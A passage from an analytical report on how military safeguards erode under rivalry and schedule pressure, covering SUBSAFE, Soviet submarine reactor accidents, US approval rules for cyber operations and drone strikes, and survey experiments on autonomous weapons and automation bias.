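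Normalisation of deviance explains how a safeguard can erode a long way without anyone deciding to abandon it, but not what starts the erosion. At NASA it was mainly the launch schedule, with no enemy involved, so gradual erosion in a military isn't by itself evidence of rivalry. The idea is also easier to apply after a disaster than before one, because organisations often relax rules that experience has shown to be too strict, and from the inside this can look exactly like the erosion of a safeguard they still need.

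### What came back, and for how long

After Jutland the Royal Navy tightened its rules for handling cordite and fitted better barriers against flash. The changes lasted through the war, but the two main fleets hardly fought again, so crews had little reason to go back to their old habits.

The strongest new safeguard for Patriot took the decision to fire away from the Army. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Approval was often too slow to stop a ballistic missile, but Iraq launched no more that Patriot had to intercept, so the delay caused no harm and the restriction lasted for the rest of that war. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017, 14 years after the shootdown.

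Changes inside the Army were less thorough. The Army taught operators to question the system and increased oversight of firing decisions. In a later test of software meant to fix Patriot's problems, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to approve the software anyway, on the promise of later fixes. By 2017 the Army had still not lengthened training substantially.

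The Navy paused operations worldwide after the *McCain* collision. In October 2017 its Pacific surface force announced that it was checking all surface warships for readiness, starting with those based in Japan. The Navy also tightened control of waivers, and in 2018 Congress barred ships from being based overseas for more than ten years. The U.S. Navy (2020) told Congress that it had broken the "normalization of deviation" and restored "firebreaks" by better balancing operations with training and maintenance. The Navy was assessing its own reforms, however, and in 2021 the GAO was still reporting understaffed ships and crews with too little sleep. The Navy already had a much older model in SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme it created after losing a submarine in 1963.

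## Two nuclear submarine fleets compared

The American and Soviet navies competed with nuclear-powered submarines for much of the Cold War, and most of these boats used the same type of reactor. Several Soviet submarine reactors melted or exploded, but there is no public evidence that any American one did. Both navies were under competitive pressure, so that pressure alone can't explain the difference. But they differed in money, industry and openness, so the comparison can narrow down the causes but can't prove any of them.

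### How large the gap is

The two worst kinds of reactor accident are a loss of cooling, which lets the fuel overheat, and a criticality accident, in which a chain reaction runs out of control. Reistad and Ølgaard (2006), in *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants*, count six losses of cooling and five criticality accidents on Soviet nuclear vessels. One of the eleven happened on a civilian icebreaker, the *Lenin*. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, knew of no accident of either kind in any Western navy.

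The gap in sinkings is much smaller. By 1996, accidents at sea had left three Soviet and two American nuclear submarines on the seabed. The American sinkings killed 228 people, more than twice as many as the three Soviet ones. Russia then lost the *Kursk* with 118 men in 2000. (Lists that include diesel boats, such as the one in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Families of Russian Sub Casualties Need Help* (2005), make the Soviet record look worse.)

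All these counts are uncertain. Ølgaard rejected 19 of 54 reported Soviet accidents and one of six American ones as not credible, and warned that more Western accidents than Soviet ones might be missing. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, notes that the Soviet navy kept details of a 1970 sinking secret until 1991. The Soviet reactor accidents left some physical evidence, because the navy dumped seven reactors in the Kara Sea with fuel it couldn't remove. A serious American accident would also have left a ruined reactor to dispose of, so the US Navy would have struggled to hide one for decades.

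The Soviet Union and Russia also had more chances for something to go wrong. They built 255 nuclear-powered warships, many with two reactors each.

### K-19

K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear-powered submarine to carry ballistic missiles. The Soviet navy got its first nuclear submarine about four years after the US Navy did, according to the Naval Submarine League, and Soviet leaders wanted a match for America's new Polaris missile submarines. According to Cryptologic Almanac's *The Widowmaker*, a history by the US National Security Agency, construction of K-19 began in October 1958 and the submarine was launched less than six months later. One of its reactors lost pressure for no known reason in February 1961, but the submarine still left for a large naval exercise that June.

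Ølgaard pieced together what happened next from Russian and Western sources. During an earlier test, the pressure gauges had failed and the reactor's pipes had probably taken twice the pressure they were designed for. The captain, who was in charge of the test, didn't report this, so nobody made repairs. On 4 July 1961 a pipe cracked. When the crew reported falling pressure, the captain kept chasing the exercise's pretend enemy at full speed.

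The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept producing heat and reached 800°C. The crew had to build a cooling system out of spare piping and the drinking water supply. Teams of three welded it beside the reactor in shifts of five to ten minutes, wearing gas masks and raincoats. The system worked, but eight men died of radiation sickness, and some sources give a much higher toll.

Accounts conflict on why the crew had to improvise. In some, the builders left out the backup cooling system because installing it would have delayed the submarine and because the navy wanted experience with the new type. In another, the system was installed but failed. If the builders did leave it out, both reported motives fit a navy trying to catch up, but no document from the time confirms the decision.

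The K-27 accident is better evidence that operational demands overrode a safety concern. In May 1968 the liquid-metal coolant in K-27's reactors needed cleaning, but the navy ordered the submarine to join an exercise and rejected the crew's protests. Particles in the coolant then blocked its flow, and part of the fuel melted.

Rivalry explains other Soviet accidents less well. The *Lenin*, an icebreaker, had no military rival, and all five criticality accidents happened in port or at shipyards while the reactors were shut down. In February 1965, workers refuelling a submarine lifted the reactor's lid too high with the control rods attached, which started a chain reaction. In August 1985, workers at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, made almost the same mistake, and a steam explosion threw fuel out of the submarine and killed ten people.

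Secrecy may have made it harder to learn from such accidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006) says the Soviet Union hid K-19's accident until 1990. In a passage reproduced by Awesome Stories, the submarine's captain recalled that doctors falsely diagnosed the survivors with "asthenic vegetative syndrome". But engineers with security clearance could still have passed on warnings, and no available evidence shows whether the workers in 1985 had heard of the 1965 accident.

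### Naval Reactors

In the United States, one office, Naval Reactors, was responsible for the reactors throughout their lives. Hyman Rickover, who had doubted the submarine treaty in 1935, ran it from its creation in the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so an admiral who disliked one of his decisions couldn't simply order him to change it. His office approved reactor designs, supervised manufacturers, chose and trained the officers who would run the reactors, and inspected crews at sea. Later directors have served eight-year terms.

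Long tenure changes an official's incentives. An officer who will move on in two years can postpone a repair and leave the consequences to a successor. Rickover could expect to still be in charge when a weak design failed, and he couldn't blame another department for the training or the maintenance.

NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), from a joint study with the Navy, describes how the office worked two decades after Rickover left. It had few layers of management, and staff could reach the director quickly. Important decisions needed the agreement of the programme manager and every relevant technical manager. The office had no separate safety department because safety was part of everyone's job.

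The director of Naval Reactors had to both deliver working reactors and keep them safe. The office was therefore not an independent technical authority in the strict sense, which is one that can block a system on safety grounds and does not answer to those responsible for schedule or output. The arrangement depended heavily on the director's judgement, and an equally powerful director who cared more about speed could have done great damage.

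### *Thresher* and the start of SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the USS *Thresher*, the first submarine of the Navy's most advanced class, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. Bad pipes caused the loss, even though the submarine had a good reactor.

*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, gives the Navy's account of the loss of the submarine *Thresher*. *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that this did not delay the boat. They found 14 per cent substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. One or more probably burst, and the spray shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice then probably blocked the air that should have emptied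 the ballast tanks and lifted the boat.

The sequence of events is still in dispute. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, reports that acoustic experts doubt the flooding explanation, because a leak at that depth would have made a noise that is absent from recordings of the sinking. But the joints were defective whether or not one of them sank *Thresher*, and the shipyard had chosen how many to test based on its schedule.

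Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that deliberately covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface after flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors, and SUBSAFE doesn't try to ensure that the submarine can complete its mission.

Suppose a shipyard replaces a valve on a seawater pipe. By 2003 the process worked as follows:

1. Before opening the pipe, the yard fills in a form that identifies the work and the standard it must meet. The people who authorise, perform and certify the work must all sign.
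2. The yard keeps records showing where the valve came from, who fitted it and how it performed under test. Without these records the Navy can't certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".
3. If the valve falls short of the standard, the programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, can't waive the requirement. An engineer with formal authority over that technical area must assess the risk and approve any exception.
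4. Auditors check a sample of the records and the installed equipment.
5. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with the technical authority and the safety office in the room. Any of the three can stop the process until they have resolved a problem.
6. The submarine goes to sea for trials, and a further review decides whether it can operate without restrictions.

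The exceptions are waivers, like those for the destroyers based in Japan, but the Navy's Pacific commanders both needed those destroyers at sea and decided whether they could sail with expired certificates. The power to stop certification also goes further than the powers of the Pentagon's testing office, which can criticise a weapon but can't veto it.

The three roles weren't fully independent. In 2003 the safety office and the submarine engineers belonged to the same directorate, whose head certified submarines after major maintenance. A separate engineering office, which Sullivan led, had the final say on technical requirements.

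### What happened to *Scorpion*

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It has lost one since, the USS *Scorpion* in May 1968, and none with full SUBSAFE certification. The earlier figure includes primitive boats and wartime accidents, so it overstates the improvement. Cox lists three noncombat losses of commissioned boats between the end of the Second World War and 1963, or about one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about ten more by 2026.

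*Scorpion* was in the shipyard when SUBSAFE began. Workers replaced many of its welds but did not fit new emergency valves to shut out seawater, and the Navy had them disconnect a temporary emergency system for emptying the ballast tanks. The Navy put off both improvements until the next overhaul, then put them off again. A U.S. Naval Institute article reconstructs the second decision from Navy memos.

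A study from the time found that the average submarine spent about 40 per cent of its time in overhaul. In March 1966 a confidential memo called the delays a source of "acute political embarrassment". It blamed shipyard managers, poor planning, a shortage of skilled workers and the amount of work SUBSAFE required. The head of the Navy then chose *Scorpion* to test a shorter overhaul. It took eight months and cost $3.2 million, compared with nearly two years and more than $20 million for a normal one. In September 1967 his successor told a congressman that "urgent operational commitments" sometimes forced the Navy to put off safety work.

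The public explanation was operational need, while the private memo focused on embarrassment and overloaded shipyards. The two are consistent, since long overhauls were embarrassing partly because the Navy wanted more submarines at sea. The Naval Institute article attributes the delay to the Vietnam War and competition with the Soviet Union. Rivalry probably contributed, but with more shipyard workers the Navy might not have had to choose between long overhauls and keeping submarines at sea.

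It is much less clear that the delay contributed to the sinking, because investigators never agreed on a cause:

- The first court of inquiry listed a torpedo accident as most likely. Later photographs showed no torpedo damage.
- A group of structural experts favoured an explosion in the main battery. IUSSCAA's *Why the Scorpion Was Lost* (2018) also attributes the loss to an explosion, using underwater sound recordings.
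- The admiral in command of the Atlantic submarines suspected flooding through the rubbish disposal unit. A new latch for that unit was among 109 repairs still outstanding.

SUBSAFE would probably not have prevented a torpedo or battery explosion. If the cause was flooding near the surface, the valves and ballast system that the submarine lacked might have saved the crew. The court concluded that incomplete SUBSAFE work had nothing to do with the loss, and Rear Admiral Sullivan told Congress much the same. But the Navy had a reputation to protect, and the court relied partly on officers responsible for the submarine's condition. There is no sign that the court considered letters in which crew members complained about that condition.

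*Scorpion* is therefore good evidence that a navy under pressure postponed a safeguard, but not that the postponement caused any deaths. The Navy had partly compensated by limiting how deep the submarine could dive. After *Scorpion* was lost, the Navy quietly dropped the shorter overhauls.

### Could money, secrecy or training explain the gap?

American wealth surely helped. The Navy had spent more than $500 million on SUBSAFE by 1968 and expected to need at least $200 million more. But the United States was also rich when it built *Thresher* with hundreds of bad joints. In 1961 a US Army reactor in Idaho, outside Rickover's control, had a criticality accident that killed three people. This was a single accident at an experimental reactor on land, but it suggests that American industry alone wasn't enough to prevent such accidents.

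The quality of Soviet designs also mattered. First-generation submarines had far more fires than later ones. Reistad and Ølgaard found fewer accidents in the two decades before 2006, and this decline fits Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a bitter rival takes more care once it catches up. But the Cold War ended during those decades and most of the fleet was retired, so the decline may have had little to do with catching up.

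Secrecy probably affects the American record too, though more for minor accidents than for sinkings or meltdowns. It may also have limited what the US Navy learned from its accidents. The loss of *Thresher* led to public congressional hearings and a new safety programme, while the loss of *Scorpion* led to neither, and much of the *Scorpion* investigation stayed classified for decades.

Crew training is harder to separate from the American safeguards. Soviet submarines relied heavily on conscripts, and in 1979 an operator switched off a reactor's main cooling pumps by mistake. American crews trained longer, but Naval Reactors set their training requirements. Their better training was therefore partly a result of giving that office so much authority.

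### Later lapses

SUBSAFE weakened after two decades of success. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that the program had grown complacent and that staff had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. Although this happened during a tense period of the Cold War, the reviews blamed past success, much as Hawley did with Patriot. The Navy set up the independent safety office in 1985 and tightened its checks after the *Challenger* disaster the next year.

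Staff cuts after the Cold War created a different problem. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he worried about having enough engineers to oversee submarine work. Having fewer engineers could weaken SUBSAFE even if its rules stayed the same. In this case, the loss of a rival helped create the pressure.

In the most serious known failure, Elaine Thomas, a former head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests for more than 240 batches of steel castings for Navy submarines over about three decades. SUBSAFE auditors check that the paperwork is complete, but they can't easily tell a real test result from an invented one without repeating the test. The foundry's own staff discovered the altered records in 2017, and Thomas pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. No submarine is known to have failed because of the steel, perhaps because designers allow a margin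 for weak parts.

### Which features did the work

The narrow scope and the demand for written proof are the most likely explanations for SUBSAFE's safety record, because both date from its first year. The independent safety office can't explain the record before 1985, by which time the Navy had already gone 17 years without losing another submarine. The office may have helped mainly by keeping the programme from decaying. Duryea, in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, gives "the pressures of cost and schedule" as one reason the Navy spends so much on checking compliance.

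Memory and self-interest probably also helped SUBSAFE survive. Every year, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and many designers and senior managers go to sea on the first trials of boats they worked on. SUBSAFE protects the Navy's own people, so its survival fits the prediction that such safeguards outlast those that protect outsiders. But it kept submarines in the shipyard for long periods at the height of the Cold War, so it is still a good counterexample to the claim that a close race makes the erosion of safeguards almost inevitable.

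A military could apply the same approach to AI agents by certifying only the functions that can cause irreversible harm, requiring a record of each test, and letting engineers outside the programme block deployment. Keeping the certification valid would be harder for an agent than for a submarine's valve, which stays the same until someone replaces it. A supplier can update the model behind an agent every few months, and each update could require new tests.

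## Approval rules for cyber operations and drone strikes

The main American safeguard on cyberattacks, and on drone strikes outside declared war zones, is that a senior official must approve them. Presidents have rewritten both sets of approval rules since 2012, and enough is public to compare the versions. The United States was competing with China and Russia in cyberspace, but its drone strikes targeted members of groups such as al-Qaeda and the Somali militia al-Shabaab, which had no comparable drone fleet. If approval rules loosened in both cases, competition with a rival state can't be the only cause.

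### Who had to approve a cyberattack

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. The National Security Agency refused to release it, according to the privacy group EPIC (2013), but the text leaked in June 2013.

PPD-20 left most spying under its existing rules and concentrated on operations meant to disrupt or damage something outside the government's own networks. Suppose Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force, wanted to disable a server in the Netherlands that Russian hackers were using. Under the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, as the directive is titled, the process went roughly like this:

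1. Planners checked with other departments and the intelligence agencies, partly to avoid wrecking someone else's operation.
2. The United States asked the Dutch government for consent. Exceptions covered self-defence, military action the president had already approved, and cases where the president decided that the need was great enough.
3. If departments disagreed about policy, the dispute went to a White House working group, then to a committee of deputies and then to cabinet members. They weighed the risk of retaliation, the loss of intelligence and the precedent for other countries.
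4. The president had to approve the operation personally if it was likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States.

The head of the agency that wanted to conduct the operation decided whether step 4 applied. This was a weakness in the safeguard, though other departments could object at earlier steps.

PPD-20 also let the defence secretary act without the president's approval in an emergency, to stop an imminent attack that threatened lives or critical infrastructure, as long as the response was limited, non-lethal and unlikely to have significant consequences. Eisenhower had delegated nuclear authority because there might be no time to consult the president. That was a weaker reason for abolishing PPD-20's approval process, which mainly slowed operations that officials had time to plan.

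### The 2018 delegation

President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). NSPM-13 is still classified, so any comparison with PPD-20 relies on what officials and reporters have said about it. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities to the secretary of defense" for time-sensitive operations, according to CyberScoop's *State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops*.

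In the Dutch example, the Pentagon could now approve the operation on its own. It could also override a State Department objection without giving a reason and without the White House knowing, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Lawfare's *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*.

Critics of PPD-20 had complained of needless delay, while its defenders thought the government needed a way to consider an attack's possible repercussions. WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* reported that in 2019 a White House cybersecurity official said the new process was much quicker and had brought "operational success". These claims are hard to check because most of the operations are secret.

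Congress changed the law in the same month. Lawyers had disagreed about whether a secret military cyber operation was a covert action, which requires a written finding from the president. The annual defence act settled this by classing such operations as traditional military activity. It also authorised action through Cyber Command against continuing attack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Large majorities of both parties voted for the act, less than two years after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. Support that went well beyond one president's allies is decent evidence that rivalry contributed to the change.

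The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 in 2022. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, and Angus King, an independent senator, wrote to Biden urging him to leave the policy unchanged. In a statement, Gallagher called cyber operations "an essential deterrent against adversaries like Russia" (WisPolitics, *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*).

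Biden modestly revised the rules for approving cyber operations. According to The National Interest's *More Oversight Won't Slow Down America's Fight Against Ransomware*, the revision gave the White House and the State Department more oversight, and gave the State Department more say over warning countries whose networks an operation would enter. But the Pentagon kept its delegated authority.

### More operations, few known results

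Cyber Command carried out more than 6,000 successful operations in 2024, more than in 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says*. General Joshua Rudd, who leads the command, told Congress that it carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, a 25 per cent increase on the year before, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). He gave no breakdown, and the total may include a lot of defensive work.

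That is about 22 missions a day. PPD-20 never required the president to review each mission, which no president could do at that rate. Without a comparable count from before 2018, it is impossible to tell how much of the growth came from NSPM-13.

The best-known recent cyber operations provide little evidence about delegation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has acknowledged Cyber Command's part in the attack on Iran's nuclear sites and in the operation that removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But Trump ordered both actions, and PPD-20 already let commanders use cyber operations within a military action the president had approved.

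Faster approval doesn't seem to have stopped the rivals, though they might have done more without it. Rudd wrote in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that Chinese operators were still trying "to burrow into U.S. critical infrastructure systems". Rudd added that the administration's new cyber strategy, published in March 2026, gave cyber forces "additional operational latitude".

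In August 2026 Trump signed another memorandum, which lets vetted private companies conduct offensive cyber operations under federal control. Part of it is classified (Mayer Brown, *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*, 2026). The companies need the government's written approval before they disrupt anything, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a law firm's guide that compares the process with the one under NSPM-13. The memorandum targets foreign criminal organisations, so here the government extended its cyber powers without using a rival state as the justification.

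### Drone strikes from 2013 to 2025

The rules for drone strikes changed four times. They cover "direct action", meaning strikes and raids to kill or capture suspected terrorists.

| Rules | Civilian harm | Who could be a target | Who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (Obama) | Near certainty that no civilian would be hurt | People or objects posing a continuing, imminent threat to Americans | The president approved plans. Agency heads could approve names if senior officials all agreed |
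| 2017 (Trump) | Near certainty, but plans could include exceptions | Lawful targets from groups fighting or threatening the United States | Commanders, within approved plans |
| 2022 (Biden) | Near certainty, with exceptions only from the president | Named people, and others by exception | The president, for each name |
| 2025 (Trump) | As in 2017 | As in 2017 | As in 2017 |

The Obama White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required the president to decide on each overall plan, any American target and any other named target on whom cabinet-level officials disagreed. The head of the agency could approve other named targets without the president's approval, but had to inform the president first and could not delegate the decision. Before a strike, officials also had to conclude that capture wasn't feasible.

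The Trump White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) kept the "near certainty" standard for avoiding civilian harm but weakened many of the safeguards around it. A target no longer had to pose a threat personally, as long as the group did. Each plan set its own "level of delegation for approval" and could propose departures from the general standards. Agencies had 14 days to report on a completed operation, up from 48 hours.

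Gulf News' *Trump’s secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed* reports that commanders in the field could decide on attacks that fitted these plans. The New York Times reported in 2021 that plans for some countries had required near certainty only for women and children, while "reasonable certainty" was enough for adult men. An official who read only the general rules could have believed the civilian standard was unchanged.

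Biden suspended the 2017 rules on taking office and issued new ones in October 2022. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, the president had to approve every named target, which was stricter than Obama's rule. Striking anyone else required a separate exception from the president. (The memorandum defines "near certainty", but censors removed the definition from the public version.)

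These rules had large gaps. They didn't apply in Iraq or Syria (Kokotakis, 2023) or to strikes defending American or partner forces. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that the government had repeatedly used the exception for partner forces to justify deadly strikes in Somalia. The rules did tighten approval, but for fewer strikes than their text alone would suggest.

Trump revoked Biden's rules on 30 January 2025, ten days after returning to office, and restored the 2017 rules. In February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a directive giving commanders in Africa more freedom to choose targets. A senior defence official told reporters that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of mistakes and civilian deaths, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

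### Somalia after the change

The United States carried out 124 airstrikes in Somalia in 2025, almost double the previous record of 63 in 2019, according to *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). It had carried out 106 in 2026 by 3 December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). Both articles appeared on Antiwar.com, which opposes the campaign, but the counts come from US Africa Command.

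The new rules can't explain all of this increase. Very similar rules were in force in 2019, when there were half as many strikes. The rules allowed commanders to strike more often, but the number of strikes also depended on how hard the government wanted to fight and on how much help its Somali partners needed.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the change made each strike more dangerous for civilians, because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. A Guardian investigation found that strikes on the town of Jamaame in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children, as DeCamp reported in *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026). That is serious evidence about one attack, but it can't establish the rate of civilian deaths across the whole campaign.

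### Was rivalry the cause?

Officials justified loosening the drone rules without citing competition from a rival state. The 2017 text referred to the need "to keep pace with the evolution of the terrorist threat". In 2025 an official said White House involvement had made the military too slow to hit targets that might move, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). A White House spokesman blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes*.

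Supporters of NSPM-13 also said that approvals took too long. An official's complaint about slow approval is poor evidence of a race between countries, because delays can hinder an operation even without a rival. For example, a militant may leave a house before permission to strike arrives, whether or not any other country has drones.

Ideology was probably part of the cause, because the timing of the rule changes fits the presidents' political beliefs better than it fits events abroad. Trump loosened the drone rules in 2017 and the cyber rules in 2018, Biden tightened both in 2022, and Trump loosened them again after returning to office. In February 2025 his administration also dismissed the top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Hegseth said this would ensure there were no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief".

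But Biden tightened the rules for drone strikes much more than those for cyber operations. He took back approval of drone targets and left most of the delegated authority over cyber operations in place. Rivalry may have made the cyber rules harder to tighten, since their defenders could point to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and nobody had an equivalent argument for keeping the drone rules loose.

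Visible harm may also explain the difference between the drone and cyber rules. In August 2021 an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, and the Pentagon had to admit its mistake. Cyber operations rarely leave victims that journalists can find, so presidents face less pressure to restrict those operations. The comparison is modest evidence that rivalry helps keep loosened rules in place, and it can't establish whether the cyber rules would have loosened without rivalry.

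### What Congress could see

Members of Congress waited more than 17 months to see NSPM-13, according to Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman quoted by MeriTalk. After reading it, Langevin said he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place", so the memorandum had apparently looked worse to him while it was secret. But the Pentagon had already been using it for over a year, so he would have been late to catch anything dangerous in it.

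Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it when a president delegates such authority. A 2017 law also requires written notice to the armed services committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive offensive operations. Neither requirement restores the power to object beforehand, which the State Department had under PPD-20.

Another law, covering military force more broadly, requires the president to tell Congress when the legal and policy rules change. Biden's White House (2022) reported its new drone rules under this law within weeks. The Trump administration's report for 2025, *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (White House, 2026), records the return to the 2017 rules. Its entry for Somalia reads "No change", although strikes there doubled the old record that year. The entry concerns how the government applied the law, so it may well be accurate. But a legislator who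 relied on it would not have known that the rules now governed a much larger campaign.

The public usually had to wait years to see the rules for drone strikes. According to PBS, the Obama administration issued a summary of its rules in 2013 but didn't release a redacted version of the full text until 2016. Trump's 2017 rules stayed secret until the Biden administration published a redacted version in 2021.

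### How long a president's rule lasts

Obama, quoted by NDTV, hoped to leave behind "an institutionalized process" for drone strikes. His rules lasted about four years. Trump's lasted a little over three before Biden suspended them, and Biden's lasted just over two. The cyber directive PPD-20 lasted nearly six. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, and in 2025 the government could reuse the drone rules from Trump's first term instead of writing new ones.

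Every version of the drone rules sets a standard of near certainty that no civilian will be hurt. But presidents have repeatedly changed who decides whether a strike meets that standard and who can allow an exception.

Rules that a president sets alone are easy for the next president to tighten or loosen. A statute is harder to undo, whether it adds safeguards or removes them. Biden could revise NSPM-13 by himself, but he couldn't repeal the 2018 law that had made secret cyber operations easier. In June 2026 Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence AI that EPIC criticised in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). A later president can replace that memorandum without Congress too.

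## Experiments on officers, the public and human reviewers

Drone and cyber approval rules changed at the same time as presidents, wars and budgets, so nobody can be sure what would have happened to the rules without a rival. An experiment can isolate the rival's effect. Researchers tell a randomly chosen group that an enemy has a weapon, tell another group nothing about it, and compare their answers. These experiments are less realistic than actual decisions because people filling in a questionnaire don't face the consequences of their choices.

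### Does a rival change what people will accept?

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about fully autonomous weapons. A majority opposed them, and opposition was highest among active-duty troops. The result mattered legally because the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war, appeals to "the public conscience" where no treaty applies.

Carpenter had asked about autonomous weapons without describing any circumstances. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reported two survey experiments that described some. Americans were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more supportive of using the weapons when this would protect American troops.

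Participants were randomly assigned to read about a rival or not, so this is good evidence that rivalry by itself changes what people accept. But they were members of the public judging whether to build a weapon, not whether to remove a safeguard from one. The result about protecting troops also shows that opinion can shift without competition from a rival.

Horowitz put the finding more strongly in a talk, saying that moral qualms go away once people hear that adversaries already have the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. But a rise in support doesn't show that qualms go away, since some people may keep them and decide that the threat outweighs them. Carpenter rejected the 2016 experiment as a test of conscience in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Opinion under threat is probably the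 more useful measure, however, for predicting what the public would let a government do.

A larger and more recent survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covers nonlethal uses of AI as well as lethal ones. It polled 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. Support fell as uses became more lethal and more automated, and fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. Support for military AI was higher among people with hawkish views on foreign policy and among Europeans who distrusted Russia.

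Jungherr and colleagues did not expect to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. They suggest that some respondents may regard military AI as dangerous but necessary. That would fit a belief that countries are in a race, but the survey didn't vary the threat from a rival, so it can't show that fear of one caused the support. The survey does suggest that a government would meet less public resistance to dropping human approval for network defence than for air strikes.

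Officers' views matter more directly, since they will use the systems. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran a conjoint experiment on officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He showed each officer descriptions of imaginary systems whose features varied at random, which let him estimate how much each feature mattered. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that officers trusted AI more for high-level decisions when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, left people some control and was subject to international oversight.

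These officers, at least, did not see oversight only as a burden. A safeguard could even speed up adoption if it persuaded officers to use a system they would otherwise avoid. But officers can also approve systems they don't trust, as Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*.

Wargames put people under more pressure than questionnaires do. In 2020 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which describes a game set in a future Asian crisis where both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. There was only one game, with no comparison game in which people controlled every weapon, so it can show how such escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

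### A test of whether people follow a machine

The best-known experiment on automation bias in a military task is Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. It involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and worked like this:

1. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds, with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right.
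2. In each of ten further rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft.
3. In most rounds they then received advice, from either an AI system or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.
4. They kept their answer or changed it.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI system, the rate varied with how much participants already knew about AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with some, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while people who know more understand its limits.

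The rate of changed answers is a poor measure of judgement, though, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. The experts' 16 per cent is also lower than the 20 per cent that Horowitz and Kahn treat as a sign of aversion among beginners. Their separate result on accuracy is better evidence. Among people who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

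If the pattern holds for soldiers, a military that gives everyone a chatbot but trains few people to use it, as the Pentagon did with GenAI.mil, could leave many users at the riskiest point on the curve.

### West Point cadets and the public

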